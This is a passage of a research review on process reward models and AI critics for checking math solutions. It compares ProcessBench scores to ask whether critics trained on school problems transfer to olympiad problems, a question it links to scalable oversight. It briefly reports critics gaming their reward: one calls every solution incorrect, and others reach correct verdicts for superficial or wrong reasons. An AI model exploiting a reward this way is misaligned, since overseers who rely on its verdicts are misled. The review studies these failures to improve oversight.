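The acceptance rate rises by about 16 points on both subsets, so the GSM8K cut-off was too strict. Error-location accuracy barely changes. On Omni-MATH, the better cut-off recovers only 2.1 of the 49.8 points that Skywork-PRM-7B lost between GSM8K and Omni-MATH, so the strict cut-off accounts for little of the drop. The score is still only about half that of the PRM trained on PRM800K.

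Papers still differ in which dataset they use to set cut-offs. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) follows Zheng and colleagues in using GSM8K, while *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses MATH for the PRMs that output scores. Differences of a few points between PRMs in separate papers may therefore come from the cut-off.

### Three training sets and one starting model

A fairer test of the training data keeps the starting model fixed. In *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) trained three PRMs from Qwen2-Math-1.5B, a small open model for mathematics. They trained one on PRM800K, one on Math-Shepherd's data, and one on Epic50k, a set of 50,000 labeled steps that they built.

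Epic50k uses only MATH problems. Its labels come from repeated completion, as Math-Shepherd's do, but a single successful completion is not enough to mark a step as good. Sun, Du and colleagues ask how much the step changes the chance of success:

contribution = (estimated chance of a right answer after the step) / (estimated chance from the problem alone)

A step counts as correct if its contribution is above 0.5. If a model solves a problem 60% of the time from scratch but only 20% of the time after a certain step, that step's contribution is one third, so it counts as wrong even though some completions still succeed. Two different models complete each solution, and on hard problems both keep sampling until there are enough correct completions to compare. The estimate also weights completions by the probability the model assigns them, whereas Math-Shepherd only counts them.

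The table gives F1 on ProcessBench for the three PRMs, with Skywork's small PRM for comparison.

| PRM | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PRM800K | 34.0 | 55.3 | 34.2 | 41.0 |
| Trained on Math-Shepherd data | 48.9 | 34.1 | 9.8 | 13.7 |
| Trained on Epic50k | 55.6 | 36.1 | 20.2 | 30.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 59.0 | 48.0 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

Sun, Du and colleagues point out that their PRM beats Skywork's on both olympiad subsets, even though theirs was trained only on MATH problems and Skywork's started from a newer model. The 0.9-point lead on OlympiadBench, which has 1,000 solutions, is too small to mean much, but the 10.8-point lead on Omni-MATH is harder to dismiss. Skywork's PRM is ahead on the two easier subsets, so the PRM that did better on easy problems again did worse on the hardest ones.

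The PRM trained on PRM800K is a better counterexample than the one Sun, Du and colleagues chose. It too was trained only on MATH problems, and it scored 41.0 on Omni-MATH, nearly as much as the 7-billion-parameter version, but only 34.0 on GSM8K. Difficulty alone can't explain the errors of a critic that does worse on grade-school arithmetic than on olympiad problems. This result also shows a weakness in the "share kept" measure, because a poor GSM8K score alone can push that share above 100%.

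Critics trained from the same starting model scored between 13.7 and 41.0 on Omni-MATH, depending on the training set. The comparison doesn't isolate which property of the data caused the difference. PRM800K has human labels and is about sixteen times the size of Epic50k. Epic50k has a stricter labeling rule than Math-Shepherd, but its problems are also harder on average. Math-Shepherd includes grade-school problems from GSM8K, while for Epic50k, Sun, Du and colleagues took twice as many problems from each of MATH's levels 4 and 5 as from each of the lower three. Epic50k's advantage over Math-Shepherd could therefore come partly from training on harder problems, which would support the case that critics trained on easier problems fail on olympiad ones.

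The ranking also depends on the task. The PRM trained on Epic50k found fewer olympiad errors than the one trained on PRM800K, but it was slightly better at choosing among 128 solutions to each MATH500 problem. It did better with two of three solvers and lost by 0.4 points with the third.

### Unfamiliar questions and unfamiliar steps

When a critic trained on MATH struggles with both GSM8K and olympiad problems, the reason may simply be that its inputs are unlike its training data. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) develop this explanation in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* and distinguish two ways the inputs can differ.

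Zhu and colleagues converted the questions from GSM8K, MATH and OlympiadBench into numerical vectors that reflect their meaning, and plotted them. The three sets occupy different regions, with MATH closer to OlympiadBench than to GSM8K.

The other concerns the steps, which vary from one solver to another. In one of their examples, the task is to find the largest of five unknown numbers from their pairwise sums. GPT-4o analyzes the sums and calculates, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model sets up equations, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one tries out cases and gets the answer wrong. A PRM trained on one solver's style may misjudge another's, even on a familiar type of question.

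Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to show the PRM worked examples. For each problem, a search finds similar questions whose solutions have labeled steps. A second search finds steps in those solutions that resemble the one the PRM is about to judge. The retrieved questions and steps both go into the prompt. They trained the PRM on PRM800K, again starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and drew the examples from PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, so none of the examples were olympiad problems.

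To measure what each search contributes, they trained versions without one or both. The table gives F1.

| Examples shown to the PRM | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 67.5 | 55.8 | 50.9 |
| Similar questions | 74.9 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 54.4 |
| Similar steps | 67.5 | 69.2 | 58.9 | 56.3 |
| Both | 74.6 | 71.1 | 60.2 | 57.3 |

Zhu and colleagues say that their gains grow with difficulty, which is true when their system is compared with other groups' PRMs. The full system scores 6.4 points higher on GSM8K and 13.0 points higher on Omni-MATH than the PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained. But about half of the Omni-MATH lead remains without any examples, so that half must come from other differences in training. The examples add 9.0 points on GSM8K, 3.6 on MATH, 4.4 on OlympiadBench and 6.4 on Omni-MATH. They help least on MATH, the source of the training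 problems, and most on GSM8K, the easiest subset.

That pattern supports the idea that unfamiliarity hurts a critic, but it explains much less of the drop from easy to hard problems. The examples raised scores everywhere without closing that gap. Between GSM8K and Omni-MATH, the PRM without examples lost 14.7 points and the full version lost 17.3.

Searching for similar questions accounts for nearly all of the gain on GSM8K. On Omni-MATH, searching for similar steps helps more, adding 5.4 points on its own against 3.5 for similar questions. This may be because many steps in olympiad solutions resemble steps in school solutions, even though no school problem closely resembles the olympiad problem itself. That would fit the argument that hard solutions consist largely of ordinary steps, but a difference of about two points is weak evidence for it.

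Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their search is better at matching wording than mathematics. The letter p may stand for a prime in one problem and a probability in another, so two steps can look alike but be unrelated. Searching only the solutions to similar questions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### ProcessBench scores since then

The scores from December 2024 are low by current standards. The prompted 14-billion-parameter model in *Process Reward Models That Think* scores 15 points higher on Omni-MATH than QwQ-32B-Preview, which is more than twice its size.

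*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a PRM that learned from the solutions in PRM800K without using their labels. It beat a language model prompted as a judge by 8 points of F1 on GSM8K and 14 on OlympiadBench, and its error-location accuracy on Omni-MATH was 15 points higher. Its advantage was larger on olympiad problems than on grade-school ones, even though the training solutions were all to MATH problems. If critics trained on easier problems failed on olympiad ones, the advantage should have been smaller there.

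Step labels still seem to matter. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a new training method that improved on an ordinary supervised process reward model (PRM) by 9.2% under the same conditions. The method also beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, an older Alibaba model trained with far more step supervision, on MATH, but the Alibaba model had the best overall score. A PRM trained on automatically guessed step labels did very badly.

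These results compare one method with another, and it is uncertain how much of the gap between easy and hard subsets remains for the strongest models of 2026. The gap was 10.8 points for o1-mini, the best model in the original test. A critic that scores above 80 on every subset can't have a gap much larger than that. The gap may never close completely, because annotators disagreed on Omni-MATH, which makes some of its labels doubtful.

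### Solvers trained on one level of difficulty

The case for failure also draws on two 2025 studies of solvers, which seem to contradict Hase and colleagues' finding that easy data recovers most of the benefit of hard data. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) suspected that earlier work had sorted questions by the wrong kind of difficulty. School grade and number of steps reflect what people find hard, which may not be what language models find hard.

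They turned to item response theory, a method that testing organizations use to rate exam questions. It estimates the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every question together, from the record of who answered what correctly. In the simplest version, which they used,

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering it correctly. If its ability is two units below, the chance is 12%. The test-takers were thousands of language models whose answers were already public.

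The resulting ratings hardly match human ones on most of the datasets. For language models, the hardest tenth of one dataset includes a third-grade science question that asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is moving.

Kordi and colleagues split six datasets, including GSM8K and MATH, into ten groups from easiest to hardest. They trained seven Qwen and Llama models on one group at a time by having them imitate correct answers, and tested each on the other nine. Training helped less as the gap in difficulty grew, and sometimes the trained model did worse than the untrained one. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, models trained on the easiest group improved on nearby groups, but the gains fell off quickly from about the middle of the range. On GSM8K, the gains carried over moderately well for the Qwen models, while most of the Llama results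 showed no transfer.

Some of this may be due to the training rather than the difficulty. Each of the ten groups of GSM8K questions has about 130 questions, which is a small training set. Training on the solutions supplied with MATH made every model worse, until Kordi and colleagues replaced them with correct solutions written by language models. Their MATH problems were also all from level 5, so even the "easy" ones were hard by the usual grading.

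Difficulty for humans is arguably the better measure for the practical question about critics. Developers train on easier problems because people can label them cheaply, and a question that third-graders can answer is cheap to label even if language models get it wrong.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, which is closer to how developers now train solvers. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sort MATH problems into five new levels, from direct use of a basic rule to reasoning from first principles. They trained separate copies of two Qwen2.5 models on each level and tested every copy on equal numbers of problems from all five. The table shows the percentage of level-5 problems solved. The middle column applies Hase and colleagues' formula to the smaller model, with level 5 as the hard training data.

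| Training data | 3-billion model | Gap recovered | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | – | 50.0 |
| Level 1 | 32.5 | 40% | 50.0 |
| Level 2 | 35.0 | 50% | 47.5 |
| Level 3 | 45.0 | 90% | 50.0 |
| Level 4 | 47.5 | 100% | 55.0 |
| Level 5 | 47.5 | 100% | 52.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models trained on easier data fail to generalize to harder problems, but the results for their smaller model support a weaker conclusion. Training on level 1, the easiest problems, raised its level-5 score by 10 points, less than half the gain from training on level 5 itself. Training on level 3 produced nine tenths of that gain. Hase and colleagues also observed that transfer weakens as the difference in difficulty grows.

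The figures are rough, since scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests only 40 problems per level. The 10-point gain is then four problems, and the larger model's differences are one or two problems in either direction. Chen and colleagues also chose the best version of each trained model by its score on this same test. In a separate test on the training problems, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model solved 43.5% of level 5, almost twice its 22.5% on this test, so its low starting score in the table may be partly bad luck.

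Neither study trained a critic. A solver that practices on routine problems has little chance to learn how to find the key idea of an olympiad solution, but a critic only has to check that idea. Kordi and colleagues note that Sun, Yu and colleagues found critics could generalize to harder problems where solvers might not. But checking becomes more like solving when only someone who could have found a step can check it. The ProcessBench annotators had reference solutions to help them, and a critic usually has none.

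## Whether training gains reach olympiad problems

Comparing each trained critic with its own starting model on the same olympiad test shows how much training on school problems adds to its score. If checking an olympiad step took as much insight as finding it, the gain would be small. Several groups have published scores since 2025 that allow this comparison, all for critics that write out their reasons before giving a verdict.

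*DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter critic in two stages and tested it after each one. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used only MATH problems, and a longer 2025 version of the paper breaks the scores down by subset. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) and *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded critics for correct verdicts and for critiques that helped the solver fix its mistakes. *RL Tango* trained its critic alongside its solver.

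In the table, imitation means training on finished critiques (usually called supervised fine-tuning), and RL means reinforcement learning.

| Critic | Training problems | Source of labels | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCritic-7B, imitation only | MATH | People, for each step | Imitation of 4,500 critiques by a larger model |
| DeepCritic-7B, PRM800K version | MATH | People, for each step | The same, then RL on 40,700 solutions |
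| DeepCritic-7B, NuminaMath version | GSM8K, MATH and olympiads | Final answers, through repeated completion | The same imitation, then RL on 14,200 solutions |
| GenPRM-7B | MATH | Final answers, through repeated completion, where a judge model agreed | Imitation of 23,000 examples by a larger model |
| RefCritic-14B, two versions | About 120,000 problems from NuminaMath-1.5 | Final answers | Imitation of about 10,000 critiques, then RL |
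| *RL Tango*'s critic | 455,000 problems from Eurus-2-RL-Data | Final answers | RL alongside the solver |
| Critique-RL, 3B and 7B | GSM8K, MATH and AQuA | Final answers | Imitation of 6,000 critiques, then RL |

The next table gives F1 on ProcessBench before and after training, with the gain in brackets. Both RL versions of DeepCritic-7B start from the version trained by imitation. For GenPRM-7B, the starting scores are those Yang and colleagues reported for the model it was trained from. Critique-RL has no row because Xi and colleagues measured their critics in other ways.

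| Critic | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCritic-7B, imitation only | 42.9 → 59.2 (+16.3) | 36.6 → 61.2 (+24.6) | 25.5 → 46.0 (+20.5) | 25.9 → 43.0 (+17.1) |
| DeepCritic-7B, RL on PRM800K | 59.2 → 74.0 (+14.8) | 61.2 → 72.9 (+11.7) | 46.0 → 60.9 (+14.9) | 43.0 → 57.2 (+14.2) |
| DeepCritic-7B, RL on NuminaMath | 59.2 → 70.7 (+11.5) | 61.2 → 65.9 (+4.7) | 46.0 → 57.6 (+11.6) | 43.0 → 53.5 (+10.5) |
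| GenPRM-7B | 71.9 → 78.7 (+6.8) | 69.9 → 80.3 (+10.4) | 56.4 → 72.2 (+15.8) | 46.8 → 69.8 (+23.0) |
| RefCritic-Qwen-14B | 61.7 → 81.9 (+20.2) | 52.6 → 71.2 (+18.6) | 43.1 → 60.7 (+17.6) | 41.3 → 58.1 (+16.8) |
| RefCritic-R1-14B | 75.9 → 86.3 (+10.4) | 76.2 → 82.0 (+5.8) | 63.6 → 72.3 (+8.7) | 59.6 → 67.6 (+8.0) |
| *RL Tango*'s critic | – → 53.1 | – → 48.2 | – → 37.8 | – → 36.3 |

For every critic with a score from before training, the gains on the two olympiad subsets are about as large as those on GSM8K and MATH, or larger. How much we can conclude from this about training on easier problems depends on what each critic trained on.

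### DeepCritic's gains on school and olympiad problems

Yang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model that often approves a step after merely restating it. To teach it to check more carefully, they had the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critique each step of solutions from PRM800K. The larger model then critiqued each step again, either checking it in a different way or looking for flaws in the first critique. They kept a solution only if the second critique agreed with the human label on every step, and they merged the two critiques into one. In the resulting data, the first critique had wrongly approved 565 of 4,100 false steps, so the 7-billion-parameter model also trained on examples of a critic correcting itself.

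The second stage, reinforcement learning, used more PRM800K solutions but no written critiques. The critic received a reward of 1 if it identified the step that annotators had marked as the first error, or if it accepted a solution in which they had found no errors. Otherwise it received 0.

This stage raised F1 by 14.8 points on GSM8K, 11.7 on MATH, 14.9 on OlympiadBench and 14.2 on Omni-MATH. With 1,000 solutions in each olympiad subset, gains of this size are much too large to be due to chance, although the small differences between them could be.

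Over both training stages, the critic gained 31.1 points on GSM8K and 31.3 on Omni-MATH. Training on MATH barely changed the gap between the two subsets, which was 17.0 points before training and 16.8 after. The critic's lower score on olympiad problems therefore comes from its starting model.

Reinforcement learning raised the critic's scores on GSM8K and Omni-MATH by about the same number of points, but the relative gains differ. It closed 36% of the gap between the critic's previous score and a perfect 100 on GSM8K, but only 25% on Omni-MATH. As a percentage of the previous score, the gain was larger on Omni-MATH (33%) than on GSM8K (25%).

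Reinforcement learning raised the critic's score from 46.0 to 60.9 on OlympiadBench and from 43.0 to 57.2 on Omni-MATH. The critic had no more critiques to copy at this stage, so this part of its gain on olympiad problems must come from practice on MATH solutions. The earlier imitation stage might only have passed on what the larger model could already do. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the model the critic imitated, scored a similar 41.9 and 43.1 in the same tests.

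PRM800K covers most of MATH, so the critic may have trained on some of the problems in ProcessBench's MATH subset. Zheng and colleagues excluded that subset's problems when they trained their own PRM. Any overlap would raise the critic's MATH score but not its olympiad scores.

This result relies on human step labels for MATH problems, which are expensive to collect. DeepCritic is good evidence that a critic can apply what it learns from school competition problems to olympiad problems, but it doesn't show that training on labels derived from final answers would generalize as well.

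Yang and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning stage a second time with labels that need no annotators. They took problems from NuminaMath, a large public collection of competition problems, and estimated the step labels by repeatedly completing each solution from each step. Their rule was stricter than Math-Shepherd's. They labeled a step as the first error only if every completion from that step and all later steps failed, and more than half the completions from each earlier step succeeded. They discarded flawed solutions that didn't fit this pattern.

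This version trained on olympiad problems as well as GSM8K and MATH, so its gains can't count as transfer from easier problems. It still scored lower than the version trained on MATH with human labels, by 3.3 points on OlympiadBench and 3.7 on Omni-MATH. Better labels may not be the only reason, because the human-labeled version also had nearly three times as many solutions to learn from.

### More errors found, more sound solutions rejected

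F1 combines error-location accuracy and the acceptance rate, which the cells below list in that order. On olympiad problems, DeepCritic's training improved one but worsened the other.

| DeepCritic-7B | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.0 / 82.4 | 23.2 / 86.0 | 15.0 / 86.4 | 15.4 / 80.9 |
| After imitation | 43.5 / 92.7 | 47.0 / 87.7 | 32.8 / 76.7 | 30.2 / 75.1 |
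| RL on PRM800K | 60.9 / 94.3 | 64.3 / 84.2 | 52.3 / 72.9 | 48.0 / 71.0 |
| RL on NuminaMath | 56.5 / 94.3 | 57.4 / 77.3 | 49.8 / 68.4 | 45.8 / 64.3 |

On both olympiad subsets, the version trained on PRM800K locates more than three times as many errors as the untrained model, but it also rejects more correct solutions. On OlympiadBench, the share of correct solutions it accepts falls from 86.4% to 72.9%. On the grade-school problems in GSM8K, training improves error detection too, and the share of correct solutions accepted rises from 82.4% to 94.3%.

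More frequent objections, which would also make the critic reject more sound solutions, can't by themselves explain the gain. During reinforcement learning on PRM800K, error-location accuracy on Omni-MATH rose by 17.8 points while the acceptance rate fell by 4.1. Random extra objections would seldom identify the right step of an eight-step solution.

The false alarms most likely occur because sound olympiad solutions contain steps the critic can't follow. A model trained to look hard for mistakes may flag such a step, where the untrained model would have accepted it. The version trained on NuminaMath rejects even more, over a third of the sound Omni-MATH solutions, even though its training data included olympiad problems.

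A critic can also identify the right step for the wrong reason. Yang and colleagues include a problem about four consecutive positive even integers whose sum is a perfect square. The solution lets x be the smallest integer, writes the sum as 4x + 12 = y², and claims that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. Yang and colleagues mark this claim as the error. The untrained model approves it, and the trained critic rejects it as too strong, on the grounds that y only needs to be even.

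But the claim is true. If y = 2k, then x = k² − 3, and since x is even, k must be odd. So y − 2 = 2(k − 1) and y + 2 = 2(k + 1) are both multiples of 4. The critic did not account for x being even. An annotator could still fault the solution for not explaining the claim, so the critic's answer may deserve credit on the benchmark even though its stated reason is wrong.

### GenPRM and labels from answers to MATH problems

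Zhao and colleagues more directly address what training on easier problems can achieve without human step labels. They used the 7,500 problems in MATH's training set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote up to 2,048 solutions per problem, so that even hard problems would yield both right and wrong ones. A second model then completed each solution 32 to 128 times from each step, with more completions for problems the first model rarely got right.

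To avoid accepting false steps that still lead to a right answer some of the time, Zhao and colleagues label a step by how it changes the chance of success:

progress = (share of right answers after the step) / (share of right answers before the step)

Zhao and colleagues measure a step's progress by dividing the success rate of completions after the step by the rate before it, and count the step as correct if the result is at least 0.8. If 50% of completions succeed before a step and 30% succeed after it, the progress is 0.6 and the step counts as wrong, although it would count as correct under Math-Shepherd's rule. Epic50k uses a similar ratio but compares each step with the problem alone instead of the previous step.

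A larger reasoning model from Alibaba, QwQ-32B, then wrote the training critiques. For each step, it wrote an analysis and a short Python program to check the step, then received the program's output before giving its verdict. Zhao and colleagues discarded a whole solution if the labels from repeated completion disagreed with a judge model's labels on even one step. This filter removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples.

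GenPRM-7B is a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fine-tuned to imitate these examples. DeepSeek made that starting model by training a small Qwen model on reasoning generated by its much larger R1. The size of the gain depends on whose scores for the starting model we use, because Tang and colleagues also tested it and got higher scores.

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
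| Starting model, tested by Yang and colleagues | 71.9 | 69.9 | 56.4 | 46.8 |
| Starting model, tested by Tang and colleagues | 75.3 | 74.4 | 63.5 | 56.9 |
| GenPRM-7B | 78.7 | 80.3 | 72.2 | 69.8 |
| Gain | 3.4 to 6.8 | 5.9 to 10.4 | 8.7 to 15.8 | 12.9 to 23.0 |

The two groups used different prompts and different ways of extracting the step number, and these differences alone moved one unchanged model's Omni-MATH score by 10 points. A single gain of that size, measured by comparing scores from separate papers, is therefore weak evidence of improvement. With either set of starting scores, however, the gain grows with problem difficulty, and on Omni-MATH it is more than three times the gain on GSM8K.

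GenPRM is perhaps the cleanest test so far of transfer from MATH to olympiad problems, since every training problem came from MATH and nobody labeled steps by hand. It is a less clean test of answer-based labels, because QwQ-32B wrote the critiques and the agreement filter dropped any label that didn't match a language model's judgment. QwQ-32B averages 83.7 on ProcessBench, against 75.2 for GenPRM-7B, so the critic learned from a model that was already better at judging olympiad solutions than it became. The critic saw QwQ-32B's critiques only on MATH problems, but it didn't have to learn how to check solutions from right and wrong answers alone.

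Zhao and colleagues trained a second critic on the same data with the reasons and code removed, and its results suggest that those habits mattered more than the labels. This critic gives only a yes or no for each step. It scored 63.9, 65.8, 54.5 and 55.9 on the four subsets. On GSM8K, MATH and OlympiadBench, that is below both sets of scores for the starting model, which writes out its reasoning. The same labels therefore gave no clear benefit without the written reasons. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that, for critics trained on GSM8K, written reasons helped more as the mathematics got harder.

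The Python checks contributed little on olympiad problems. *GenPRM* compares a critic trained on written analysis alone with the full version, which also uses code, taking the majority verdict of eight critiques from each. The full version scored higher on the grade-school problems of GSM8K (81.0 against 76.4) but slightly lower on OlympiadBench (78.4 against 80.5). A program can confirm a calculation, but it is less useful for judging whether an argument covers every case.

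The smallest GenPRM, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored slightly lower on grade-school problems (52.8 on GSM8K) than on olympiad problems (54.5 on Omni-MATH). The small PRM that Sun, Du and colleagues trained on PRM800K also scored lower on the grade-school problems.

### Rewards for the verdict alone

Critics can't learn by imitating a stronger model's critiques when no stronger model exists, which is the situation that matters most for scalable oversight. *RL Tango* trains its critic without such critiques, by rewarding it for agreeing with the answer check.

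The learning algorithm helps to explain why this critic ended up calling every solution incorrect in early runs. The algorithm samples five critiques of the same solution and strengthens those that earn more than the others. When all five say "incorrect", none has a better verdict than the rest, so the critic learns nothing about verdicts from that solution even if the solution was right. *RL Tango* counters this by weighting each example according to how common its kind is:

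weight = 1 / √(number of solutions of that kind)

If 90 of the 100 solutions in a batch are wrong, each of the 10 right ones gets three times the weight of a wrong one. The right solutions then make up a quarter of the total weight instead of a tenth. In practice, *RL Tango* averages the weights over recent batches so they change smoothly.

An example from the paper shows how weakly this reward depends on finding the error. The problem is to count the whole numbers n for which the square root of (log n² − (log n)²) / (log n − 3) is real, with logarithms to base 10. The answer is 901, since n can be 1 or anything from 100 to 999. The solver gets 1,000. Its first clear error is in step 12, where it divides a positive number by a negative one and treats the result as positive.

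The critic flags an error one step too early. Its stated reason is that a whole number n can't lie between 0 and 1, but the interval is for log n. It then calculates a count of 899, which is also wrong. Its overall verdict of "incorrect" would earn the full reward for correctness in training.

The critic still finds a fair number of errors in olympiad-level solutions, with F1 scores of 37.8 on OlympiadBench and 36.3 on Omni-MATH, compared with 53.1 on GSM8K and 48.2 on MATH. *RL Tango* calls this the best result among models of its size, but the comparison omits a PRM of the same size that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K and that scores higher on all four subsets. The critic's result is still notable because, unlike that PRM, it was trained without human step labels.

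There is no score for the untrained base model, so the nearest comparison is again with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The critic leads it by 16.6 points on GSM8K, 11.6 on MATH, 8.1 on OlympiadBench and 8.9 on Omni-MATH. Unlike DeepCritic's gains, these leads shrink on harder problems, but they don't measure how much the critic improved through training.

We also don't know whether the training problems were easier than the test problems. *RL Tango* describes them as 455,000 questions with answers from a collection called Eurus-2-RL-Data, and gives only indirect evidence of their difficulty. Before reinforcement learning, the solver got 66.6% of MATH500 and 28.1% of OlympiadBench right, but it got most of the training problems wrong at first. The training problems were therefore harder on average than MATH, unless the more random sampling used in training badly hurt the solver's accuracy. So *RL Tango*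 is evidence that rewarding a critic's verdicts can teach it to locate errors, but not that the skill carries over from easier problems.

Tang and colleagues used the same basic reward and did test their critics before and after. They trained one critic from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and one from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Both first imitated about 10,000 critiques by a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and then went through reinforcement learning, which in its last phase used a reward with two parts:

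reward = (1 if the verdict matches the answer check) + (share of revised solutions that are right)

The second part applies only when the critic correctly rejects a wrong solution. The solver then uses the critique to write eight revisions. If three of them reach the right answer, the critic receives 1 + 3/8. A critique that points to the real error should lead to more successful revisions, so this part indirectly rewards finding the error, even though no one labels individual steps.

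On ProcessBench, the Qwen version gained 20.2 points on GSM8K and 16.8 on Omni-MATH, and the DeepSeek version gained 10.4 and 8.0. The two olympiad columns seem to be swapped in the rows that Tang and colleagues copied from ProcessBench. Their own measurements don't seem to have this problem, since their retest of DeepCritic-7B agrees with the original results. Swapping the columns would change these gains by less than a point.

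Critics trained only on verdicts and revisions can thus become much better at locating errors in olympiad solutions. But Tang and colleagues took their training problems from NuminaMath-1.5, a later edition of the collection that supplied olympiad problems for DeepCritic. They removed proofs, multiple-choice questions, and problems that the solver got right in all eight attempts or wrong in all eight. The remaining problems may still include many olympiad problems with short answers, so it is unclear whether these gains transferred from easier problems.

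Their harder tests measure how often the solver is right after one round of critique and revision. The figures below are percentages of problems solved. AIME 2025 is the 2025 edition of the exam.

| Critic | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, untrained | 14.5 | 45.8 |
| After imitation | 15.0 | 46.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 21.2 | 55.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, untrained | 50.0 | 78.8 |
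| After imitation | 51.3 | 78.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 56.3 | 80.3 |

Imitation barely helped the solver, although it seemed to make the Qwen critic far more accurate. In a preliminary test on AIME 2025, the share of correct verdicts rose from 51.8% to 80.6%. Tang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the critic reaching correct verdicts for superficial reasons. The solver gets only 14.4% of these problems right, so if the tested solutions were a typical sample, a critic that rejected every one would be correct about 86% of the time, which is more often than the trained critic.

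### Outcome labels on GSM8K and MATH alone

One could test inexpensive labels directly by training a critic with reinforcement learning on answer checks for GSM8K or MATH problems alone, then comparing how well it and its starting model locate errors in olympiad solutions. None of the critics in the two tables was trained this way. DeepCritic's PRM800K version used human step labels, GenPRM-7B was trained to imitate a stronger model, and the other critics with ProcessBench scores were trained on mixed or ungraded problems.

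Xi and colleagues come closest on the training side. They trained on GSM8K, MATH and AQuA (a set of multiple-choice algebra word problems) and used no stronger models. For the imitation stage, they used critiques from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, selected by whether the solver's revised answer was right.

Xi and colleagues first tried rewarding the critic only for the solver's revised answer. Depending on the exact reward, the critic either left right answers alone but fixed few wrong ones, or fixed more wrong answers but also led the solver to change right ones. Each critic became better at judging one kind of solution, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other. The researchers therefore trained the critic in two stages. The first rewards the critic only when its verdict matches the answer check, and the second adds a reward when the revised answer is right.

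The percentages below are the solver's accuracy after revision, for the 7-billion-parameter models. The critic was not trained on SVAMP, which contains elementary word problems, or on TheoremQA, which contains mostly university-level questions that require a theorem.

| | MATH | SVAMP | TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver without a critic | 45.7 | 80.3 | 19.4 |
| Critic after imitation | 51.8 | 83.0 | 20.5 |
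| Critic after reinforcement learning | 58.4 | 89.7 | 21.4 |

Reinforcement learning raised the solver's accuracy over imitation alone by 6.6 points on MATH and 6.7 on SVAMP, but by only 0.9 on TheoremQA. With the 3-billion-parameter models, the increases were 4.4, 3.6 and 1.5 points. This is the least encouraging result for transfer among these studies, and the training method used is the closest to what developers could do cheaply.

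The TheoremQA result may reflect the solver's limits more than the critic's. A solver that gets a fifth of the questions right may be unable to fix a solution even with a perfect critique. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter critic's share of correct verdicts rose from 67.6% to 85.2%. The same measure on TheoremQA would show whether the critic's judgment carried over.

Testing on ProcessBench could answer the question more directly. Xi and colleagues prompt their critic to judge every step before judging the final answer, so the first step it marks as wrong could serve as its answer on the benchmark. They have released their code. Testing the critic on the benchmark's OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH solutions after imitation, and again after the first stage of reinforcement learning, would isolate what training with answer checks on school problems adds.

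## What lowers accuracy: harder problems, longer solutions, stronger solvers or a weak critic

Training on MATH raised DeepCritic-7B's score about as much on Omni-MATH as on GSM8K, but the trained critic still scored 17 points lower on Omni-MATH. Harder problems may explain the gap, but olympiad solutions are also longer and often come from stronger solvers, and the critic may be unable to solve the problem itself. If length is the cause, developers could train the critic on longer solutions to school-level problems, whereas a critic that can't follow the mathematics needs a better underlying model.

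ProcessBench can't separate these causes because they change together. Zheng and colleagues left four solvers out of the olympiad subsets: the two original Llama 3 models and the two models with 1.5 billion parameters. Those four wrote almost half of the flawed GSM8K solutions. The last two rows of the table add up the counts that Zheng and colleagues give for each solver.

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
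|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean steps, sound solutions | 5.1 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 7.4 |
| Mean steps, flawed solutions | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.9 | 8.6 |
| Flawed solutions with ten or more steps | 3% | 18% | 34% | 29% |
| Flawed solutions by the four solvers left out later | 46% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Flawed solutions by solvers with 70 billion parameters or more | 18% | 31% | 45% | 47% |

A bug in the code kept Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, two of the larger solvers, out of the MATH subset. If larger solvers make subtler mistakes, the MATH scores are somewhat too high.

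### Fifteen models as solvers and critics

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, varied difficulty, solver and critic separately. They took 2,347 mathematics problems from eight test sets, including GSM8K, MATH500, OlympiadBench and the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Fifteen language models attempted every problem 64 times each. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The average success rate gives each problem a score:

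difficulty score = average over the 15 solvers of (right answers / 64)

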